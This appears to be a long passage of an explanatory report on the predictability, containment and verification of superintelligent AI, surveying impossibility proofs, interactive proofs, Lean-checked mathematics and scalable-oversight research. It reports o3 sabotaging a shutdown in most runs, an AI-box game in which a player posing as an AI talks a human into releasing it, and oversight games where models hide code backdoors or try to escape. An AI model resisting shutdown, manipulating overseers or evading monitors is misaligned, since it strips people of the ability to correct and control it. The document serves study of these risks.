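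In the strong form, a system uses facts that people don't know, so they would not recognise its plan as good even if they saw it. Yudkowsky's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand running cold river water over the walls, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they would lack the physics needed to see why it works. They could not have predicted this solution, and could have verified it only by building it and feeling the cold air.

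### When the goal is unknown

The drive to the airport is reassuring because the passenger knows where the driver is going. If he didn't know, he could predict only that they would arrive wherever the driver wanted to go, which wouldn't help him decide whether to get into the car.

We can know a system's goal and still be unable to predict its side effects. The friend could reach the airport on time by running red lights and driving along the pavement. Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are unsafe. The chess example doesn't show this problem, because only the result of the game matters. A laboratory that asked an AI system to cut its electricity bill might correctly predict a lower bill but not foresee that the system would switch off the ventilation at night. Foreseeing that would require predicting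 the system's actions, which the laboratory can't do under Vingean uncertainty.

A goal that included everything people care about would close this gap, because the predicted outcome would then include the side effects, but Russell argues that people can't state their purposes that completely.

Bostrom was more hopeful in a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes. He argued that people will create the first superintelligences and should be able to influence their values. Forecasters could therefore list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold at the time, and predict that the world will settle into whatever state best satisfies one set of them. This forecast works only if developers give machines the values they intend, and many pessimists doubt that developers will succeed.

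### Subgoals that suit almost any goal

We may be able to make some predictions without knowing a system's final goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals. Bostrom developed this idea into the "instrumental convergence" thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A machine whose goal is to prove theorems or make paper clips has the same reason to disable its off switch as Russell's machine, whose goal is to cure cancer. The thesis lets us predict a kind of action, such as keeping the power on, but not how the system would do it.

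We can also reason in reverse, from a result to the intelligence that produced it. Arbital's entry on Vingean uncertainty, which Yampolskiy quotes, gives the example of people finding a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry power efficiently and that an intelligent designer put them there, without knowing what the power was for.

Yampolskiy goes further and claims that every instrumental goal reduces to a drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. This is hard to accept, because a system with a modest task, such as keeping a greenhouse at the right humidity, might gain nothing from more intelligence than the task requires.

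Recent criticism has narrowed the thesis. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what rational agents would choose if their desires were picked at random. He found some bias towards leaving less to chance, preserving the agent's present desires and keeping more options open for later. He found no such bias towards the other subgoals on Bostrom's list, and concluded that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

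*Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (Christian Tarsney, 2025) concludes that the thesis that AI agents will tend to seek power contains some truth but may have limited value for prediction. Often we can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know what the agent wants. For example, a fleet of cargo ships is more useful than a television station to some agents and less useful to others. Tarsney thinks the thesis is more useful for predicting an agent that has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal.

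Defenders can answer that developers do not pick goals at random but train systems to finish long projects. Money, computing power and staying switched on help with most of those projects.

Experiments so far can be interpreted in more than one way. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then repeated the experiment with a clear instruction that shutdown took priority over the task, and the resistance disappeared. This suggests that the model was trying to finish its work rather than to survive. Blocking a shutdown to finish a task is still roughly what Omohundro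 predicted, because instrumental convergence does not require a system to value survival for its own sake.

### Physical and mathematical limits

The physicist Michael Nielsen replied to Vinge that the laws of physics let people rule out some futures. If those laws are right, no superintelligence will send a message faster than light or turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. Bostrom went further and forecast from physics that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

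Mathematical proof can rule out some outcomes more firmly. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Their program Chinook can play without ever losing, so no superintelligence will beat it by legal moves.

These limits are reliable, but they rule out little that people fear. Neither persuading an official to hand over a password nor designing a virus breaks a law of physics. People also understand chemistry much better than persuasion. According to an Arbital passage in Yampolskiy's paper, the psychological tricks people have discovered so far were often very surprising.

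### Trends in AI performance

Engineers can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, and AI researchers have found similar regularities. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls as developers use more computing power to train it. With model size and data well chosen, the loss was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation used. Ten times as much computation therefore reduces the loss by about 11%. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation.

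Forecasting a model's loss is different from forecasting what it will be able to do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie and colleagues, 2025) reviewed attempts to extrapolate performance on particular tasks from smaller models to larger ones. Performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

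### Forecasting success and failure

Other researchers try to predict whether a model will succeed at a particular task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had a language model rate about 16,000 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge each question requires. They used the results of 15 models to estimate the difficulty each could handle on each scale. A separate program then compared these estimates with a new question's ratings to forecast whether a model would answer it correctly.

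Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reported that these forecasts were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. How impressive that is depends on how often the models succeed. If a model answers 75% of questions correctly, someone who always forecasts success will be right 75% of the time. The method does have the advantage of predicting success or failure without predicting any of the answer.

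Models are less reliable at predicting their own performance. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Casey Barkan and colleagues asked models, before they attempted a task, whether they would succeed. Every model tested was overconfident, although most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail.

Rare failures often matter most for safety. A model that gives dangerous instructions once in a million conversations probably won't do so in a test of a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful response, then measured how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added more prompts. By extending the trend, they could forecast the risk for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they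 had tested. A company can use such a forecast to judge whether to expect a failure, but not to identify the prompt that will cause it.

All of these methods assume that a system will behave after release much as it did in tests. If a system recognised tests and behaved differently in them, the forecasts would be wrong, and probably too optimistic. The forecasts of success also depend on thousands of answers that someone has marked as right or wrong. If a system's work is too difficult for anyone to mark, forecasters have no record from which to predict whether it will succeed next time.

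## Has anyone proved that a superintelligence cannot be controlled?

Several authors claim that mathematics or logic already shows that people could not control a superintelligence. In the best-known example, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use computer science to argue that total containment is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can calculate. Two of them worked at a Max Planck institute, and the title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, is broader than the theorem supports.

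### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero will stop, but one that counts up from one until it reaches a negative number never will. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can tell the two kinds apart in every case.

Suppose someone wrote a perfect halting checker. Someone else could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts it will run forever. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so it isn't perfect.

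Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly in every case. According to Rice's theorem, published in 1953, every yes-or-no question about what a program computes is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to safety as follows:

1. Suppose that a perfect harm detector exists, which can tell for any program and any input whether running the program would harm people.
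2. Take any program, and run it in isolation so that it can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a second program that runs the first one and, if the first one finishes, does something harmful.
4. The second program harms people if and only if the first one halts.
5. The detector's verdict on the second program would therefore reveal whether the first one halts.
6. This would work for every program, which Turing showed to be impossible. So there is no perfect harm detector.

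Even a short program's behavior can be hard to predict. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed this up to about 4 quintillion, but nobody has proved it. A student could write a dozen-line program that tests each even number from 4 up and wipes her hard disk if it finds an exception. To know whether the program would ever wipe the disk, she would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

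Her program has no intelligence, so the difficulty doesn't come from intelligence. She can also keep her files safe without solving the problem, by not running the program.

That option doesn't count as containment as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, because their control strategy must block a program if it would harm people and allow it otherwise. If Goldbach was right, the student's program is harmless, so a strategy that blocks it fails.

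The theorem about harm detectors is proved. The paper applies it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input and can do at least one harmful thing. It supports this assumption by citing how complex the machine and the world would be, but doesn't prove it.

### Every program or one program

The main reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. It points out that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict.

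Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program anyone could write, but it doesn't rule out a guarantee about one system whose builders chose its structure so that they could prove something about it.

Alfonseca and colleagues use the "busy beaver" puzzle to show how hard the problem is, but it also shows that a problem with no general solution can be solved in particular cases. The puzzle asks which of the simplest computers with a given number of internal states writes the most symbols before it halts. No procedure solves it for every number of states. For five states, the record holder dated from 1989 and ran for 47,176,870 steps, but they noted that about 40 rival machines remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and proved that the 1989 machine was the winner.

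Alfonseca and colleagues expect a superintelligence to be much harder to analyse than a five-state machine. They also reject restricting it to a class of programs that people can verify. They argue that it would need powerful sensors, a general programming language and the state of the world as its input to help with epidemics or poverty.

CSER answers that builders could design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to calculate. This shows only that a verifiable superintelligence is not mathematically impossible. Nobody has shown how to build one, and developers make today's most capable systems by training large networks whose workings they only partly understand. CSER grants that AI systems may be unpredictable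 in practice and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

Alfonseca made a stronger claim in public than the theorem supports, but he presented it as his opinion. Pearson (2016), writing in *Motherboard*, raised the idea that developers could make an algorithm behave properly from the start. Alfonseca wrote that he believed it "would not be feasible" to make sure that a superintelligent AI never caused harm. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, declared containment impossible. The 2021 version says "total containment" instead, and concedes that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero.

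### Checkers that may refuse

A checker can avoid the halting problem if it can reject programs it is unable to verify. Linux, the operating system on most web servers, lets users load small programs into its core, but only after a checker verifies that they will finish and stay within their own memory. Until 2019 the checker rejected every program with a loop, including many that would have finished. Users put up with this because they could usually rewrite a rejected program. Researchers have found bugs in the checker that let harmful programs through, so the guarantee also depends on the checker's own code being correct.

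Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose something similar for AI. They accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but argue that developers can build models from parts already proved to be safe. For any model that is certain to finish its calculation, they also suggest adding a separate program, the judge, which inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a fixed safe answer.

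The filter works by construction, but someone has to write the judge, and Melo and colleagues call this the main difficulty in practice. A judge that blocks insults is easy to imagine, but writing one that predicts whether a proposed change to a bank's lending rules will ruin people in five years would require much of the knowledge that the overseers lack.

The guarantee can also fail when a model runs in a loop, using each output to choose its next step, because the judge approved only single outputs and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues would therefore force the system to stop after a fixed number of steps. This makes its safety decidable in principle, but not necessarily in practice, because a model that accepts 1,000 bits of input (about 125 characters of text) has 2^1000 possible inputs, roughly 1 followed by 301 zeros.

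Safety can be much easier to check over a limited period. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a paper about agents that accept human correction, proves that no verifier can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever do something unsafe. It also proves that a verifier can efficiently decide, with a small chance of error, whether an agent stays safe for a fixed number of steps. However, an agent could do something during those steps that causes harm later. The verifier would miss this unless the definition of "unsafe" covered the preparations as well as the harm.

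### Agents with tools

The newest impossibility results are meant to apply more closely to real systems. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) studies AI agents that combine a language model with a computer on which the model can run programs. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, but once it can run any program, predicting what it will do can be as hard as the halting problem.

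Franco and Gershenson's proof uses an agent that runs a harmless program on whatever input it receives and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. They show that for some harmless programs, no algorithm can decide which inputs will lead to danger. This partly answers CSER, because it concerns one agent instead of all possible programs. But they constructed that agent to be undecidable. The result shows that some agents with general tools are impossible to verify, and leaves open whether a developer could build a useful one that can be verified.

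If the agent's memory and running time are limited, its safety becomes decidable, but the problem is "PSPACE-complete", meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Every known method can take exponentially long on the worst cases, though ordinary cases may be much easier.

Franco and Gershenson also report that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose a hospital has one agent that can read patients' records but can't send messages, and another that can send messages but can't read records. If someone connects them, they can leak a diagnosis, which neither could do alone. Anyone who wants to use several AI systems as a safeguard would therefore have to check the group as well as each member.

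### Systems that rewrite themselves

A system certified as safe might not stay safe if it can change its own code. The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to this case and proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every system whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite.

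One of those conditions is that the rule for rewriting turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a system that can make only changes already known to preserve safety. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that developers could restrict rewriting in this way, or make the system wait for a new check after every change. He thinks the first option would reduce the system's capacity to improve and the second would cause long delays. He also writes that his result "does not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe".

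He also argues that adding AI supervisors can't solve the problem. A supervisor able to check everything a general system might do would have to be just as general, so it would need a supervisor of its own, and so on. This argument depends on every supervisor also rewriting itself without restriction, but developers could freeze a supervisor's code. It also depends on the supervisor having to work out the system's behaviour unaided. If the system had to supply a proof that its next action was safe, a much simpler program could check the proof, though it would have to block safe actions whose proofs were too long or too hard to find.

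### Yampolskiy's broader case

Besides using the halting problem, Yampolskiy argues in a *Nautilus* essay with the philosopher Tam Hunt that control requires people to explain an AI system's choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. They think all three abilities are limited because today's systems are black boxes, Yampolskiy's unpredictability proof rules out perfect prediction, and people can never be completely certain even of a mathematical proof or a piece of software. They conclude that the control problem has no solution.

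The limits are real, but the conclusion depends on two further premises. One is that control requires all three abilities. David Smerdon beat the chess engine Komodo without predicting its moves, and a patient can refuse an operation she doesn't understand. People who can't explain or predict a system may still be able to restrain it, at least while they hold enough of the resources.

The other premise is that merely probable safety is unacceptable when the stakes are this high. This is a judgement about risk that no theorem could prove. Hunt defends it in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, arguing that a superintelligence would exploit any hole, however small. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told him that nothing in the real world is perfect, but some solutions are "good enough".

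Hunt's argument has some force because a hostile system, unlike a bridge, might search for the one flaw in a million that lets it out. The Go programs trained to beat KataGo found a flaw of this kind in its play, even though they were weak players. This is a reason to expect small flaws to matter, but it doesn't prove that every safeguard will fail.

Hunt and Yampolskiy add that safety has to last as long as humanity does. If the risk of catastrophe were 0.1% every year, the cumulative risk would be about 10% after a century and 63% after a thousand years. But if the annual risk started at 0.1% and halved every decade, the cumulative risk would never exceed 2%. A small annual risk therefore becomes a near certainty over time only if people fail to keep reducing it.

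Yampolskiy draws a milder practical conclusion than Hunt. He told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to 2%, while Hunt suggested an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion, and neither gave a calculation.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy's main paper on the subject, also gives a short logical argument that no AI system can obey every possible order. Suppose someone orders a fully obedient system to disobey. If it follows the order, it has disobeyed, and if it doesn't, it has also disobeyed. The argument is correct, but it applies equally to a dog or a soldier, and an AI system that failed to follow only this order would not be a cause for concern.

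### An argument from definitions

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, tries to prove without computer science that humans cannot control a superintelligence. The core of his ten-step argument is that a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human, and that anyone who limits what it can do must be at least as intelligent as it is. A human who limited one would therefore have to be at least as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition.

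The conclusion depends on the second premise, which Rudnick assumes. He knows it fails as a general rule, because the fungus *Ophiocordyceps* takes over the muscles of ants and makes them climb to a place that suits the fungus. He therefore applies the premise only to superintelligences, and suggests that above some threshold of intelligence only an equal can impose limits. He admits he doesn't know why this would be so.

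The first of Rudnick's two supporting arguments is that controlling a superintelligence would be like playing chess against AlphaZero, which a person could beat only by being at least as good or by cheating. But a fair game of chess starts with equal forces, which people would not have to give a new machine.

His second piece of support is an experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box and tried to persuade another person, by text alone, to let him out. The other player would receive $10 for refusing. Yudkowsky won the first two games, then played three more for higher stakes and lost two of them. The games show that some people can be persuaded to let the AI out, but not that everyone can.

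Rudnick also considers whether people could give a machine good goals before it became superintelligent, or whether a superintelligence might agree to limits. He says neither would be "significant" control, which must last as long as the machine does, because the machine might change its mind or a cosmic ray might alter its memory. Like Hunt, he demands certainty. Even a more intelligent overseer might not meet that standard, since cosmic rays would still strike the machine.

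A claim of logical impossibility fails if even one exception is conceivable. Suppose engineers run a superintelligence on a computer connected only to a battery, and the only copy is destroyed when the battery runs out after an hour. They would have limited the machine for its whole existence. Rudnick could reply that it would probably escape within the hour, but that would be an estimate of what the machine could do in practice, which definitions can't settle.

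## Can a weaker mind verify a stronger one's work?

A correct answer is often much easier to check than to find. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk to the American Mathematical Society about the 21-digit number 2^67 − 1. According to a later account by Eric Temple Bell, Cole worked the number out on a blackboard without speaking, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same result. He later said that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays", but anyone who knew long multiplication could check them.

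Computer scientists group problems like this into a class called NP. When the answer to an NP question is yes, there is a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, if a school wants to know whether a timetable without clashes is possible, seeing one is enough to prove it. Most researchers believe that some NP problems cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

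The advantage may disappear when the answer is no. If a system reports that no timetable can work, it can't prove this by showing a single timetable, and nobody knows a form of short evidence that would work for every such claim. An overseer can sometimes get around this by using randomness.

### Freivalds' test

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a system reports a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), so the last number is wrong.

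The checker tosses a coin for each column, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Suppose the result is r = (0, 1).

1. Multiplying B by r gives (6, 8).
2. Multiplying A by that gives (1×6 + 2×8, 3×6 + 4×8) = (22, 50).
3. Multiplying C by r gives (22, 51).
4. The results differ, so C is not the product of A and B.

With r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43), so the checker misses the error. It also misses the error if both coins land tails, but catches it in the other two cases.

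If an entry in the table is wrong, changing the coin for its column from 0 to 1 while the other coins stay the same changes the difference between the two sides by the size of the error, so the difference can't be zero both times. A wrong table therefore passes each trial at most half the time and passes ten independent trials at most once in 1,024, while a correct table always passes.

Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and columns the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while ten trials of the check take at most 30 million. The guarantee holds however intelligent the system is, as long as the checker tosses the coins after the system gives its answer. A system with access to the results in advance could put its errors where the check would miss them.

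### Questioning an all-powerful prover

In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, extended this idea from a single test to a conversation. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie. The prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

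Carsten Lund and colleagues found a way to check enormous sums like this, and in 1990 Adi Shamir used it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One PSPACE question is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board, which can be any size. A verifier too weak to play Hex well could question an all-powerful prover and become almost certain of the right answer.

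A small sum shows how the questioning works. Suppose a prover claims that f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy sums to 12 across the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 11.

1. The verifier asks for a formula in x alone that gives the total over both values of y. The true formula is 5x + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. To defend 12, the prover has to send a different one, such as 6x + 3.
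2. The verifier picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 4, and puts it in place of x. The prover's formula gives 27.
3. The prover is now committed to the claim that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) = 27. The verifier works out 8 + 15 = 23 and rejects it.

The lie survives only if the true and false formulas agree at the random number. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the chance is at most 1 in 101. With two variables, the verifier could have added up the four values itself. With 100 variables there would be 2^100 values, too many for any computer to add, but the verifier would need only 100 rounds of questions and one calculation of f at the end.

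The theorem shows that a weak verifier is enough, but it assumes a prover that can do calculations no physical machine could finish. A superintelligence might know that a claim was true and still be unable to answer the verifier's questions. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed that, for long calculations that can be split among many computers, the prover needs to do only moderately more work than the calculation itself requires.

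### Questions without a test

Both methods begin with an exactly stated claim, but most of what people would want to ask a superintelligence doesn't come in that form. Suppose a city asks an AI system to redesign its bus network. A short program can check that every stop gets a bus at least every fifteen minutes and that no driver works illegal hours, but no program can check that the plan is good for the city, because nobody has written down what that means. The council can add more requirements, but passing the checks will still only show that the plan meets the requirements someone thought of.

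Honesty is also hard to test. An adviser can recommend a pension fund using only true sentences and leave out the year it lost a third of its value. To notice the omission, a client has to know something the adviser didn't mention.

People can often wait for the results, as the hip patient did with her X-ray. This works if the results arrive soon and bad ones can be reversed. The council could try the new bus routes for six months, but a country couldn't try out a nuclear strategy.

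Mathematics is close to the best case for a weak verifier, because its claims can be exact and its proofs can be checked without waiting for events.

### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal frontier model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claimed results include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the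 Riemann hypothesis.

OpenAI published 700 mathematical works by AI, and about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, which a computer can check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the collection raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

The warning proved right within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, according to the blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements.

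Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's explanation that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Human checking worked quickly in at least one case if outsiders found the error. If OpenAI found it, the audit came a day too late to prevent the release, and we know less about how many errors outsiders would catch.

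Checking the rest by hand is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his field, number theory. He considered only seven relevant and found only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs without Lean.

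Some of the manuscripts are barely readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The mathematician also asked ChatGPT about the release, and it dismissed at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination". ChatGPT could be wrong about that, so its answer is little help to a reader who can't follow the proof.

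A model can produce one of these manuscripts' results in a few hours of computing, but an expert may need weeks to decide whether it is right, even though checking a result is usually easier than finding it. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented the company's attempts at ten research problems and noted that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". The group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the October release did not endorse the findings. Computers have confirmed the formal statements that have Lean proofs, but acceptance of the other results depends on experts who have only begun to read them.

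### What a Lean proof settles

Lean has a small core program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on who found the proof or how, so a person can accept a proof from a system she distrusts. She still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, and confirm that the code adds no assumptions and doesn't use the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a gap. Doing this is usually far less work than following the proof.

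However, a valid Lean proof does not show that the paper published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They take the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and give a false proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the expression equals 1, but the false factorisation gives −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation instead. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

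OpenAI said in September that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the flow of fluids. The model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean code does not match the paper. One claim in the paper is that a function's derivatives can be controlled using four extra derivatives of the input. The closest result in the code needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it are different.

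They do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem probably holds, but the explanation that people will read and build on has not been formally checked. An overseer who relied on a formal check of a system's conclusion would likewise learn nothing about whether the system's explanation was true.

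Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is in general harder than the halting problem. Like other results of this kind, this one is about handling every possible text, so an expert can still compare a single sentence with a line of code.

A later dispute was about the statement being proved. On 26 October OpenAI announced solutions to three more problems. It released the model's output on two of them and gave the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, to a committee of five physicists. The committee later published the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the Millennium problem explicitly excludes. If he is right, the proof could be valid and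 still leave the prize question open. Lean can't settle this, because someone has to decide whether the formal statement matches the original question.

### Four oversight games

Where no formal check exists, researchers have tried to measure how well oversight works as the capability gap grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as games between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. Language models of different strengths played both roles and received a separate Elo rating for each, since a model might be better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

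They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Voters should prefer a model with a 400-point lead about ten times in eleven.

The rating model has two plateaus. Below a certain level of general ability, an AI can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its skill at the game rises linearly with general ability until it plays perfectly and can't improve further.

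They tested this on a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and the player who reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the count at 16 can always reach 21 on the next turn, and the same reasoning makes 11, 6 and 1 winning numbers too. A model that has learned this strategy can't get any better at the game. The results roughly followed the predicted shape, with some deviations among weaker models.

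The four main games were closer to real supervision:

| Game | What the Guard must do | What happened as models became more capable | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right, without seeing the source text | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players by discussion and voting | Both roles improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
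| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program that passes its ordinary tests | Both roles improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | Guards improved, Houdinis did not | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but that rate is little better than the 50% a judge would score by tossing a coin. A player acting at random would almost never win the other games, so Debate's higher rate doesn't show that it is five times as safe as the alternatives.

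Backdoor Code is worrying beyond its 10.0% result, because the gap between attackers and Guards widens as both become more capable. But Engels and colleagues found that stronger models succeeded more often because more of their faulty programs worked as intended, not because they hid the faults better. Even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards.

### Oversight in several steps

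The percentages in the table come from a calculation about nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, people trust the stronger model and use it to oversee the next, until they reach the system they wanted to control. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage in some game over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. If the final system is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, a Guard that faces it directly is 400 points behind in the game and wins 9% of the time. The gap can instead be split into equal steps, with each system guarding the next, more capable one. With two steps, each contest is even, so the chance of winning both is 25%. With four steps,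 the Guard is 200 points ahead in each contest and wins 76% of the time, which gives an overall chance of 33%. With ten steps, it wins each contest 86% of the time, but the chance of winning all ten falls to 23%.

Smaller steps help here only because Guards have the advantage at equal ability. Without it, a single step across a 400-point gap would succeed 9% of the time, while two 200-point steps would both succeed only about 6% of the time. So a method designed to favour the overseer could support a long chain.

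The estimates for the four games use the best number of steps for each and depend on strong assumptions. The straight lines fitted to existing models must continue without reaching a plateau, and a model that passes must become a fully reliable Guard. Failures at different steps must also be independent, although one hidden flaw could affect every model in the chain. None of the overseers in the games was a person. The Houdinis deceived because the researchers told them to, and in Wargames another language model decided whether the escape had worked.

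These limits make the exact percentages weak evidence about a superintelligence. But the method shows what must be measured to make a safety case, and how demanding the standard is. Engels and colleagues calculate how long control would last if oversight had to succeed repeatedly and one failure were permanent. Even if each round had a 90% chance of success, the chance of still being in control would fall below half after seven rounds.

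### Learning from a weaker teacher

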